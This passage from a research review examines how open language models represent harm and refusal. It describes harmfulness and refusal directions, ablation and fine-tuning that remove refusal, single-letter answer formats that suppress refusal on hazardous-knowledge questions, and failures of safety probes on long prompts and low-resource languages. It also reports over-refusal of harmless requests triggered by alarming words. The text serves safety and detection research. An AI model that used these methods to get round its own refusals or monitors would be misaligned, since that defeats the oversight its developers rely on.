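| Harmful, but the model answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the instruction group mainly by whether the request is harmful, while those just before the reply group mainly by what the model is about to do. In Llama 2, the grouping by upcoming action appeared only in the later layers. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens, and the last token of the instruction was the only one where both kinds of mismatched request grouped by harm in all three models.

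The requests came from several collections, which is a possible weakness. Models refuse nearly everything in the two standard sets of harmful instructions, so the harmful requests they answered came partly from a third set, whose style may differ. But any difference in style would be the same at both tokens, so it doesn't easily explain why a request falls into different groups at the two tokens. The sorting is also imperfect. When the researchers averaged the score over all layers of Llama 2, many, but not all, of the harmful requests it had answered still scored as harmful.

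Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction, as the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests. They computed a refusal direction at the end of the input in the same way, using refused and accepted requests. Adding either direction can cause refusals. On harmless requests to Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals in 94 per cent of cases at its best layer, and the refusal direction caused them in every case. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

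The harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees. For comparison, the activations of refused requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted requests had −0.14.

This number is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two directions come from different tokens. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) estimated how many dimensions activations spread across in four open models, using the participation ratio that Salvatore and colleagues applied to image categories. The ratio was 9 to 15 at the token where the model switches to answering, and above 33 at tokens inside the text in the three models he compared. A direction taken from activations that vary along few dimensions will tend to lie at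 a wide angle to one taken from activations that vary along many, whatever the two directions represent. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats the near right angle he found between moral content and the decision to refuse as a result that the architecture makes more likely.

The angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions separate most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and that the overall structure recurs in five model families. An experiment has to change each direction and measure the effect to establish that they have different functions.

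### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

In an ordinary chat, a stronger harm signal and a stronger refusal signal both lead to refusal, so researchers can't tell from a refusal which signal changed. Zhao and colleagues designed a task that reverses one of the two effects. After a user's request, they added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the answer was yes and "No" otherwise. A stronger harm signal should now produce "Certainly", which usually opens a compliant reply, while a stronger refusal signal should still produce "No".

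The two directions pushed the answer in opposite ways. With harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left "No" in place. With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't. The pattern was clearest in Qwen2, but the other models and other wordings of the question gave similar results.

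When the refusal direction is added to a harmless request and the model is asked whether the request is harmful, the answer "No" is ambiguous. It is correct, but a general push towards refusal would also favour it, so the direction may have left the model's assessment unchanged or simply forced the word. A less prominent result from Zhao and colleagues is more useful. When they subtracted the refusal direction from harmless requests, the models tended to answer "Certainly". If the direction represented harm, subtracting it should have made the requests look even safer and "No" even more likely. The result makes sense if the direction controls something closer to agreeing and declining.

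The comparison isn't fully matched because the two directions were applied to different sets of tokens. The researchers applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the added question, but they applied the refusal direction to all the tokens, including the closing markers, because applying it to the instruction alone had almost no effect. They also had to adapt the question's wording to each model, since small models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request. Despite these limitations, the task is better evidence than the cosine similarity that a model can assess harm separately from deciding to refuse.

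### Many kinds of harm, and a more uniform refusal

Harmful content includes categories as different as hate speech, fraud and weapons, and one direction may not represent all of them. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for the risk categories in CatQA, a set of harmful questions sorted by type. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for the category of hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the other categories' harmfulness directions, compared with 0.89 for the same measure on refusal directions.

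The difference has practical effects. The researchers tested harmful requests from the hate, harassment and violence category and counted how often the model denied that the request could cause harm after they subtracted various harmfulness directions. It did so every time when they subtracted the category's own direction or the one for adult content. The rate was 32 per cent for the political campaigning direction and only 52 per cent for the average over all categories.

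Speaking of a single "harmfulness direction" is therefore a simplification. These models seem to have several overlapping harm signals, and averaging them gives a direction that partly fits each. Similarly, an image classifier that learned "animal" by averaging cats, deer and frogs would have a representation that partly fits each animal.

Refusal looks more uniform, though its wording varies. According to *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), earlier work extracted refusal directions for eleven categories in two models and found that adding any of them caused refusals about equally well. The main difference was in how the model worded the refusal. The paper's own experiment on Gemma-2-9B had a similar result. It added a direction computed from the difference between harmful and ordinary prompts while the model was refusing requests of another kind. The model kept refusing, but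 its use of words about unsafe content rose from about 2.6 to 10.4 per hundred tokens, compared with at most 2.2 when a random direction was added.

### Is it really a single direction?

Arditi and colleagues selected one direction per model, but the fact that it works doesn't rule out others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for a direction instead of computing a difference in means. They started from a random direction and adjusted it by gradient descent so that adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it would make the model answer harmful ones without changing its replies to harmless ones.

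The search worked, and erasing the optimised direction damaged the models less than erasing the difference in means. On TruthfulQA, the loss in score was 40 per cent smaller on average. The difference in means therefore contained some information that refusal doesn't need.

Wollschläger and colleagues next looked for several directions at once. They searched for arrows b₁, b₂ and so on, all at right angles to one another, such that every mixture

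r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

also controls refusal. With two arrows these mixtures fill a quarter of a plane, and with more they fill a cone. They found such cones, each of which contains infinitely many refusal directions.

Two directions can affect each other even if they are orthogonal. Because a network is nonlinear, erasing one direction at an early layer can change the activation along the other at a later layer. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that intervening on either direction leave the other unaffected. They found several refusal directions that meet this standard and conclude that more than one mechanism drives refusal.

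Erasing any one of several independent directions can stop refusals, which could happen if the model adds several signals together to decide. Suppose it refuses when the sum of two signals exceeds 5. A harmful request sets both to 3, for a sum of 6, so erasing either signal leaves 3 and stops the refusal. A harmless request sets both to zero, and adding 6 to either causes a refusal. Every mixture of the two directions with non-negative weights has the same two effects, so the directions form a cone even though the decision depends only on the sum.

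A cone of refusal directions is thus compatible with several signals feeding a single final readout. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' results, in which varied harm signals lead to a rather uniform refusal, but the experiments don't settle it. Gradient descent finds directions that control the output when someone adds or erases them, but the model may also make little use of some of these directions in ordinary operation.

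### Doses of a direction, and the effect of single words

A request contains many things besides its harmful content, and a difference in means between whole requests mixes them together. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, used a tighter comparison. They took 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, each with one alarming and one neutral word of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". For each prompt and pair, they appended each word separately and recorded the activation just before the reply. They then subtracted the neutral word's activation from the alarming word's, which cancels out everything the two versions share. The average difference over all 2,304 combinations of prompt and word pair is a direction for the effect of adding an alarming word.

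The words shared much of the effect. For 21 of the 24, the average shift had a cosine similarity of at least 0.82 with the overall direction. The exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade".

Zhang and colleagues then added and subtracted the direction in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, measuring the amount in multiples of the average shift that an alarming word causes. Subtracting 1.5 times this shift on prompts that ended with an alarming word lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 28 percentage points, undoing 41 to 92 per cent of the rise the word had caused. Adding the same amount on the original prompts raised the rate by 4 to 39 points. Half that amount changed refusal the same way but by less in every model, and random directions of equal length changed it by at most 2 points. The graded response and the random controls make this better evidence than a test at a single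 strength, in which a large enough change might disturb the model in some unspecific way.

The study also measured how much refusal depends on individual words. Adding an unrelated alarming word to the end of harmful prompts that the models had answered raised refusal by 10 to 49 points. In harmless prompts that the models had refused, replacing one word with a milder synonym lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. In harmful prompts, replacing the word that named the harm with a milder synonym, where one existed, lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points, although the request meant the same.

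Zhang and colleagues ranked 71,583 words by how far each one shifts Qwen3.5-4B along its direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime ranked highest, and words for styles of writing ranked lowest. Words the researchers had expected to lower refusal, such as those that suggest an educational or professional purpose, didn't lower it. The other seven models' rankings correlated only moderately with this one (rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.76).

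These results are not enough to conclude that models react to vocabulary and ignore meaning. When Qwen3.5-4B refused a harmless prompt with one of the ten most alarming words attached, it treated the word as part of what the user wanted 98.6 per cent of the time. The word had changed how the model interpreted the request, and some of the refusals may have been sensible replies to a strange message. The synonym tests are harder to explain by a change in the request, since the replacement was supposed to preserve the meaning, though language models rather than human annotators judged whether it did.

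The timing of the effect agrees with Zhao and colleagues' account. In Qwen3.5-4B, the activations at the alarming word and at its neutral partner differ mostly in ways specific to the word, and these differences hardly predict refusal. The shared component dominates only at the tokens before the reply. By then, the model has turned information about the particular word into a common push towards refusal.

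### A forced letter

A single word can raise the refusal signal, and a short instruction about answer format can prevent most of it from appearing. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) studied this with WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B received each question in two forms, one with four options and an instruction to reply with a single letter, and one without the options.

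The models refused many of the questions in open-ended form. They almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions they had usually refused in open-ended form, and they got those questions right about as often as the rest. A model's score on such a multiple-choice test therefore measures what it knows and doesn't show whether it would refuse.

Llama's activations differ between open and multiple-choice questions. Epifantsev and colleagues used the opening word "I", as in "I can't", as a stand-in for refusal, because it begins 99.5 per cent of Llama's refusals on these questions and under 2 per cent of its other answers. On open questions that Llama tends to refuse, the probability of "I" rises gradually from about layer 11 of 32. On multiple-choice questions, the model selects a letter around layers 15 to 18, and the probability of "I" stays near zero throughout.

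They also measured the cosine between the activations and a refusal direction at layer 11 of Llama:

| Input | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests | about 0.34 |
| WMDP questions Llama mostly refuses, open form | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| The same questions, multiple choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| Harmless requests | about 0.03 |

The low probability of "I" on these questions was due more to the instruction to reply with one letter than to the options. The probability was about 0.5 with only the question and the four options, and about 0.05 when the instruction was added. The effect was the same whether the instruction was in the user's message or the developer's.

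To test the mechanism, Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads that contribute most to the answer letters. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and that of "I" rose from under 0.01 to 0.05, while disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. The heads do compete with refusal, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the probability of "I" stayed far below its original 0.5. In Qwen3-8B, the difference in cosine was weak and disabling the heads didn't restore refusal.

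Epifantsev and colleagues measured refusal but didn't read a harmfulness direction at the end of the question, so the models may have represented these questions as hazardous and answered anyway. Zhao and colleagues' account implies that this would happen when something blocks refusal at the last step.

### Training a model to comply

Fine-tuning, a brief period of further training, can also disable refusal, so it provides a separate test of whether the harm signal disappears when refusal does. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful instructions paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful instructions that weren't among the examples. But the harm score of those instructions, measured at their last token and averaged over the layers, barely changed, even after 400 examples. The researchers take this as a reason to use the score in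 a detector.

Even the refusal direction partly survived the fine-tuning. The researchers again used the model's activations just before the reply, this time comparing harmful requests it now accepted with harmless ones it had always accepted. Adding the difference to the activations still caused refusals, though the effect weakened somewhat as the number of training examples grew.

Reblitz-Richardson's work may explain why the two signals fare differently. He tracked how representations form in OLMo-3, whose developers release copies of the model from many stages of training. Using short stories, fables and ethical scenarios, he built three directions that separate moral from neutral text. Their cosine similarity with the same directions in the finished base model, the model before chat training, rose from 0.87 early in pretraining to 0.999 at its end. Instruction training then rotated them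 by about 40 degrees, and later stages left them there. By contrast, the refusal direction in the finished chat model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model. Unrelated directions would have about 0.01, so the base model had some precursor, but most of the refusal mechanism formed late.

This fits Carlsmith's argument that models learn human evaluative concepts early. If so, a few hundred examples would be more likely to disturb what the model learned recently than the older concept. The evidence is only suggestive, because directions for moral stories are not the same as a direction for harmful requests. A rotation of 40 degrees is also large enough to make a probe fitted beforehand less accurate.

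The fine-tuning test was also a mild one for the harm signal. It trained models to comply, which they can do without changing how they represent the request, and it didn't directly target the harm score. Someone who knew that a detector relied on that score could train the model to lower it, the equivalent of an adaptive attack. The result shows that ordinary training in compliance leaves the harm signal nearly intact in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, though Zhao and colleagues say that larger models may differ.

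### What ablation can prove

Erasing one direction out of thousands can be enough to stop a model from refusing, but the same operation would disable any image classifier. Ablation also alters the model itself, while an adversarial example or a jailbreak alters only the input. The ablation results therefore don't show that a language model's concept of harm is as fragile as a classifier's concept of a cat.

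The earlier toy classifier shows this. Its cat weights were (3, 0), its dog weights (0, 4), and a photograph with activation (2, 1) scored 6 for "cat" and 4 for "dog". The direction that separates the two classes is (3, −4), which becomes u = (0.6, −0.8) when scaled to length one. The activation's reading along u is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, and erasing it gives

h′ = (2, 1) − 0.4 × (0.6, −0.8) = (1.76, 1.32).

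"Cat" now scores 3 × 1.76 = 5.28 and "dog" scores 4 × 1.32 = 5.28. If w is the difference between the weights, the margin after erasure is w·h′ = w·h − (h·u)(w·u), which is always zero because u points along w. The classifier can no longer separate cats from dogs in any photograph, apart from any constant preference it has for one class. Deleting the cat weights would be just as effective, because "cat" would then get the same score for every picture.

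The algebra holds for every classifier with a last layer of this kind, including both an undefended network that can be fooled by changing an image a few brightness steps and the best defended network on RobustBench. So this sort of ablation can't show whether a category resists altered inputs, and the same is true for harm.

Unlike the toy result, the language model result was not mathematically guaranteed. In the toy case, erasing the direction is bound to work because it comes from the layer that produces the answer. Arditi and colleagues found their direction by averaging over 256 instructions and erased it throughout the network. Most refusals vanished while other abilities stayed almost the same, which shows that refusal depends on a narrow signal. If it had depended on many overlapping signals, losing one would hardly have mattered. A fair comparison with images would erase a cat direction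 throughout a classifier and count how many cats the classifier still recognised. None of these language model studies ran that experiment.

Reblitz-Richardson argues that ablation shows how easily someone can remove refusal, but that a separate experiment is needed to show what information the refusal was based on. When he erased OLMo-3's refusal direction, refusals fell from 25 per cent to zero, but the model's score on moral judgements was nearly the same, at 0.73 against 0.75. The starting rate was low, so there was less refusal to remove than in Arditi and colleagues' models. To find out what refusal was based on, he swapped parts of the activations between matched pairs of requests. In OLMo-3, refusal responded mainly to a single harm direction and only a little to the broader moral content that the model used for its judgements. That finding comes from 42 pairs in one model, but in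 a similar test on Llama, refusal drew on moral content more widely.

The harm signal survived the fine-tuning, but when Zhao and colleagues subtracted the harmfulness direction, the models answered that harmful requests could not cause harm. Someone who can edit the activations can therefore change the model's assessment of a request as well as its decision to refuse. The harm signal persisted in the other experiments because they didn't target it.

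An attacker or a defender can learn from ablation which quantity matters, but not how hard it is to move that quantity by choosing the input, which the gradients measured in the image case. There is some direct evidence for refusal, since adding one word can raise it and an instruction to reply with a letter can nearly remove it. Neither experiment tracked the harm reading at the end of the instruction, so we don't know from them how sensitive that reading is to the input.

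Arditi and colleagues conclude that current safety training is brittle. That is true of open models, but someone who can only send a model messages can't erase a direction and must instead find words that suppress the same signal.

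## Whether the concepts survive rewording, new datasets and other ordinary changes

The second premise of the hopeful argument is that a harm readout keeps working when people phrase requests in unexpected ways, usually with no intent to attack the model. They may write in Swahili, put a question below a long file of code, or ask politely for something that a test set demands in a blunt command. Some readouts keep working through these changes, but others fail almost completely.

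### From one dataset to another

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe used the last layer's activations at the final token of the prompt. The researchers mixed one collection of harmful requests with one of ordinary requests, trained the probe on four-fifths of the mixture and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on these held-out requests from the same collections was above 98 per cent in every combination.

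They then tested the probes on datasets from other sources. The ordinary requests in the training data came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The ranges below are percentages across all seven models.

| Harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on Dolly | Accuracy on HarmBench | Accuracy on AdvBench |
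|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2 to 100 | 79.2 to 87.6 | 10.5 to 30.5 | 12.1 to 43.4 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8 to 99.4 | 89.0 to 95.2 | 0 to 7.5 | 0.4 to 15.2 |

The meaning of "accuracy" varies by column. The familiar test mixes harmful and harmless requests, so its figure counts both kinds of error. Dolly contains only harmless requests, so its figure is the share that the probe let through. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so their figures are the share that the probe flagged. A probe that classified everything as harmless would score 100 on Dolly and zero on the other two, and the worst probes came close to that. For Llama-3.1-70B, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions let through 94.6 per cent of Dolly and flagged 0.5 per cent of HarmBench. The larger model did no better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama, where the probe flagged 7.5 per cent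 of HarmBench.

Sentence form may explain scores this low. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". The harmful requests in AdvBench are instructions too. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would do very well on the familiar data but classify AdvBench as harmless, along with Alpaca. The last token alone might be enough to make this distinction, since questions often end with a question mark.

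Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short phrases and does not use the model's activations. On familiar data it scored between 84 and 100 per cent, and mostly above 95. A high score on these datasets is therefore possible without any grasp of harm, though this doesn't prove that the probes rely on word counts.

Papers still cite high benchmark scores as evidence that the harm signal is simple. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms, of 83 to 99 per cent on three benchmarks, and concludes that safety information in Llama-3.1-8B is linearly separable. Its probes have 12.6 million parameters, though, whereas a linear probe on one token of that model needs only about 4,100. The scores may be sound, but they don't show that a linear probe would do as well.

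### "How to make a bread"

To test what their probes had learned, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should label these rewrites harmless. Across three models and eight pairs of training collections, the probes did so for only 8 to 37 per cent of them.

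GPT-4o then rephrased the innocent requests so that they no longer followed the pattern of the harmful originals:

| Model | Innocent rewrites of AdvBench labelled harmless | The same, rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The content was harmless both times, so the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. Vocabulary also matters. The probes gave false alarms on 40 to 80 per cent of the safe questions in XSTest, which include one about killing a Python process.

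Some of the rewrites in these tests are text that nobody would type, because the instructions to GPT-4o asked for replacements that sound like the original word and suggested "lauder clothes" for "launder money". The rephrased requests were also all harmless, so a probe that flagged nothing would score 100 on them. Testing whether the probes still catch harm after rephrasing would require rephrasing the harmful originals too. The probes' results on HarmBench and AdvBench suggest that they miss many harmful requests, but those datasets differ from the training data in subject as well as phrasing.

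### A short request in a very long prompt

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found a different failure while preparing probes for use with real users. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they describe probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on short prompts because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. They then hid attack requests among harmless code in prompts that were mostly close to a million tokens long.

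A standard linear probe missed 99 per cent of these requests, although it had missed only 14 per cent of short ones. The cause is arithmetic. Such a probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose each token of a 90-token attack scores 10, each harmless token scores −1, and the probe flags any average above zero. On its own, the attack averages 10. Inside a prompt of 900,000 tokens the average is

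(90 × 10 − 899,910 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −0.999,

and the probe lets it through, even though the 90 tokens score exactly as they did before.

Taking the highest token score instead of the average solves this problem but can cause false alarms on long prompts, because more tokens can score high by accident. If each token in a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens independently had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, about 59 per cent of such prompts would set off the alarm. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected combines the two methods. It computes a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens, with learned weights that emphasise the tokens that matter most, and uses the highest of these averages as the prompt's score.

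| Readout | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks spread over several turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe, learned weights over all tokens | 87.9% | 0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Attention-trained probe, highest token scores | 0% | 44.0% | 2.7% |
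| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

The redesign did not change Gemini and used only short training prompts. If combining the same model's activations differently cuts the misses from 99 to 3 per cent, the activations already contained the information and the old probe was losing it.

Even after the redesign, the selected probe missed a quarter of the attacks that unfold over several turns and flagged 7 per cent of short, legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. Some of these errors may reflect how hard the task is, since Gemini itself flagged 14 per cent of those questions when asked to classify them. Google has put probes informed by this work into user-facing versions of Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues still list changes in the type of input as an open problem. Their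 main results cover only cyberattacks.

### Other languages

Translation changes every word but keeps the meaning, so it should be a good test of whether a concept survives rewording. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) compares three open models' refusals of harmful requests across languages. The refusal rate fell from 87.9 per cent in ten widely used languages to 43.9 per cent in six "low-resource" languages, such as Swahili, Amharic and Khmer, which have little text online. The paper examines whether the models fail to recognise harm in the low-resource languages, or recognise it and answer anyway.

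One study of 23 languages computed a harm direction from the ten widely used ones and measured how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones in the rest. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, including some in which the model rarely refused.

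However, harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages. Suppose harmful requests score 8 and harmless ones 2 in English, but 4 and 1 in Swahili. The AUROC is 1 in both languages, but a threshold of 5 would miss every harmful request in Swahili. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold. Adding more of the direction to the activations also restored many of the missing refusals, so Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often represent the harm but fail to act on it.

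Shifts in probe scores could also affect the results of other studies. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) treats an English probe's lower confidence in another language as a sign that the language has a separate representation, but a shift in the scores would also lower confidence. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, so part of the loss they find could come from a shift that a new threshold would correct.

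Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that Aziz and colleagues used harmless requests that look nothing like the harmful ones. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages, once with AdvBench against Alpaca and once with XSTest, whose 200 unsafe prompts closely resemble its 250 safe ones. The AUROC figures are for Qwen2.5-7B:

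| Language | AdvBench against Alpaca | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, showed nearly the same pattern. With look-alike prompts, the English probe is almost useless in Amharic and much weaker in Swahili and Telugu, although the easier test had shown almost no problem in any of the three languages.

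Bad translation probably doesn't explain the whole drop in AUROC. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and scored their overlap with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar overlap, but AUROC fell by 0.208 for Telugu, 0.039 for Arabic and 0.019 for Vietnamese. Translation quality can't be ruled out, because the meaning of an XSTest prompt often depends on a single word, and one wrong word barely changes the overlap score for a whole sentence. The number of tokens a language needs per word explained part of the drop. With this factor included, the amount of text available in a language no longer had a significant effect, but nine languages are too few to separate the causes.

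The French and Arabic results are also weaker evidence of robustness than they look. The researchers trained the probe on all 450 English prompts and tested it on translations of the same prompts. If a French sentence produces nearly the same activations as its English original, the probe can classify it correctly because it was trained on the original, even if it has learned nothing general about harm. The English figure doesn't have this problem, because each English prompt was tested with a probe that hadn't been trained on it.

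An English probe can also fail in Amharic because the model represents harm along a different direction in that language. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) avoided this problem by training a separate probe in each of 18 languages. It paired each of 385 AdvBench requests with a harmless request of the same structure, such as a letter encouraging peace and support in place of one inciting violence towards a group. In three models, AUROC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards in 13 of the languages, including Swahili and Hindi. In Yoruba and Zulu, it fell towards 0.5 (chance level) in the later layers.

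Ifebi and colleagues also measured the angle between each language's harm subspace and the English one. It was 40 to 65 degrees even for Spanish, Chinese, German and French, and 85 to 90 degrees for the languages with the least text. Probe weights fitted to a few hundred examples in thousands of dimensions vary with the sample, so two English probes would also lie at some angle to each other. But the gap between the groups of languages suggests that a single English direction works poorly for those with the least text. Consistent with this, a Swahili probe works better on Swahili than an English probe does, although the two studies used different prompts.

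### Pictures and speech

*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim of stability. To build their detector, the researchers first looked for the layer at which a model represents translations most similarly. For each layer, they computed the average cosine similarity between sentences and their translations, minus the average for sentences that don't correspond. In Llama-3.3-70B, this difference peaked at layer 57, about two thirds of the way through. They averaged that layer's activations over all tokens of a prompt and trained a small neural network on the averages, using 2,800 examples translated into half of the study's 73 languages.

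OmniGuard averaged 86 per cent accuracy across 53 natural languages and 73 per cent across 20 artificial codes such as base64. Similar detectors built by the same researchers averaged 88 per cent for models that take pictures and 93 per cent for models that take speech.

These averages have the same weakness as the HarmBench column above. Several of the test sets seem to contain only harmful prompts, so a detector that flags everything gets a perfect score on them. The problem shows in the results of a rival detector that flagged almost nothing, which scored 0.01 per cent on AdvBench but about 50 per cent on two collections of toxic and ordinary comments. On the four collections where such a detector scores nearer 50 per cent, OmniGuard averaged 73 per cent, which is well above chance but well below the headline figure. However, detecting rude comments is also a different task from detecting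 dangerous requests. The picture benchmarks appear to contain mainly harmful material too, so the 88 per cent is weak evidence about false alarms on harmless photographs.

Accuracy on those same four collections varied by layer, with 64 per cent at layer 10, 68 per cent at layer 75 and 59 per cent at the last layer. OmniGuard also did better in languages where the underlying model was better at telling positive from negative film reviews. Recognising harm therefore seems to depend on how well the model understands the language in general, which is no reason to think evaluative concepts are especially robust.

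### Bad probe or absent concept?

The probes may have failed because the model lacks a stable concept of harm, or because it has one but the probes learned something easier from their training data. The studies differ in many ways, so it helps to compare them side by side.

| Study | Where the readout looks | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Last token, last layer | Harmful and ordinary requests from different collections | Flags 0 to 43% of harmful requests in new collections |
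| Aziz and colleagues | Last token, a middle layer | Harmful and clearly harmless requests in ten languages | AUROC mostly above 0.85 in 23 languages |
| Balani and Panda | Last token, best layer in English | Look-alike prompts in English | AUROC 0.93 to 0.997 in seven languages, 0.56 to 0.79 in three |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Last token before the reply, every layer | Matched pairs in the language tested | AUROC at least 0.85 in 13 languages, near chance in Yoruba and Zulu |
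| Verma and colleagues | Average over tokens, layer 57 | Varied requests in about 37 languages | 73% accuracy on four mixed collections |
| Kramár and colleagues | Every token, a middle layer | Cyberattack requests and legitimate look-alikes | Misses 0 to 99% of long attacks, depending on the design |

The choice of layer alone doesn't explain Wang and colleagues' results. When they trained probes on BeaverTailsEval and tested them on AdvBench, the probes flagged 32 to 46 per cent of requests using a middle layer of three models, and 34 to 43 per cent using the last layer. Probes on the first layer already scored 94 to 98 per cent on familiar data. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracked a learned harm direction through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Readings stayed near zero for roughly the first eight layers, then rose steadily for harmful prompts. The paper reports the same pattern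 in three other models and for paraphrased prompts. If a model needs several layers to compute harmfulness, a probe that succeeds at the first layer is probably detecting something else.

Balani and Panda's results fit this account, since the harder distinction appeared in later layers. Their probes separated AdvBench from Alpaca best at layer 13 of Qwen and layer 3 of Aya, but needed layers 23 and 20 to separate XSTest's unsafe prompts from the safe ones that resemble them.

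The choice of harmless training examples seems to matter more than the choice of layer. Wang and colleagues' probes, trained on easy contrasts, raised false alarms on 40 to 80 per cent of XSTest's safe questions. Balani and Panda trained on XSTest itself and got an AUROC of 0.997 in English from a similar model. Zhao and colleagues' results support this, since the XSTest questions that their models wrongly refused still grouped with harmless requests at the end of the instruction. A suitably trained probe should therefore be able to distinguish a question about killing a Python process from one about killing a person.

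But this doesn't show that a probe trained on look-alike prompts has found a general concept of harm. XSTest repeats a few types of question, so a probe is usually tested on the same types it was trained on. The safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest also differ in wording, and Balani and Panda ruled out only prompt length as a shortcut.

In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), Dominik Schwarz trained probes on harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, then tested them on pairs of requests that share a topic and a similar form but ask for different actions. According to Balani and Panda, AUROC across three model families was 0.996 to 0.999 when the harmful and harmless requests came from different sources, but 0.59 to 0.69 on the matched pairs. Probes trained on requests from different sources therefore learn a lot about topic and style and only a little about the difference between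 harmful and harmless requests.

Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to the probes. When they asked three models directly whether a request was harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5 to 100 per cent of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. This is good evidence that the models can recognise the harmful requests that the probes missed. It is weaker evidence that their concept of harmfulness is robust, because the paper reports no such figures for the innocent rewrites or for XSTest, where a model that reacts to alarming words would make mistakes.

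Their paper also contains an argument that the concept of harm is absent. Harmful requests and their innocent rewrites land in the same place when plotted along the two axes of greatest variation. But those axes may well reflect sentence form, and harm could still be perfectly readable along an axis with less variation.

For English and other widely used languages, the bad-probe explanation fits the evidence better. It fits less well for Yoruba, Zulu and perhaps Amharic. Even probes trained on Yoruba and Zulu examples did badly in those languages, which suggests that the models tested barely represent the difference there, at least in the later layers.

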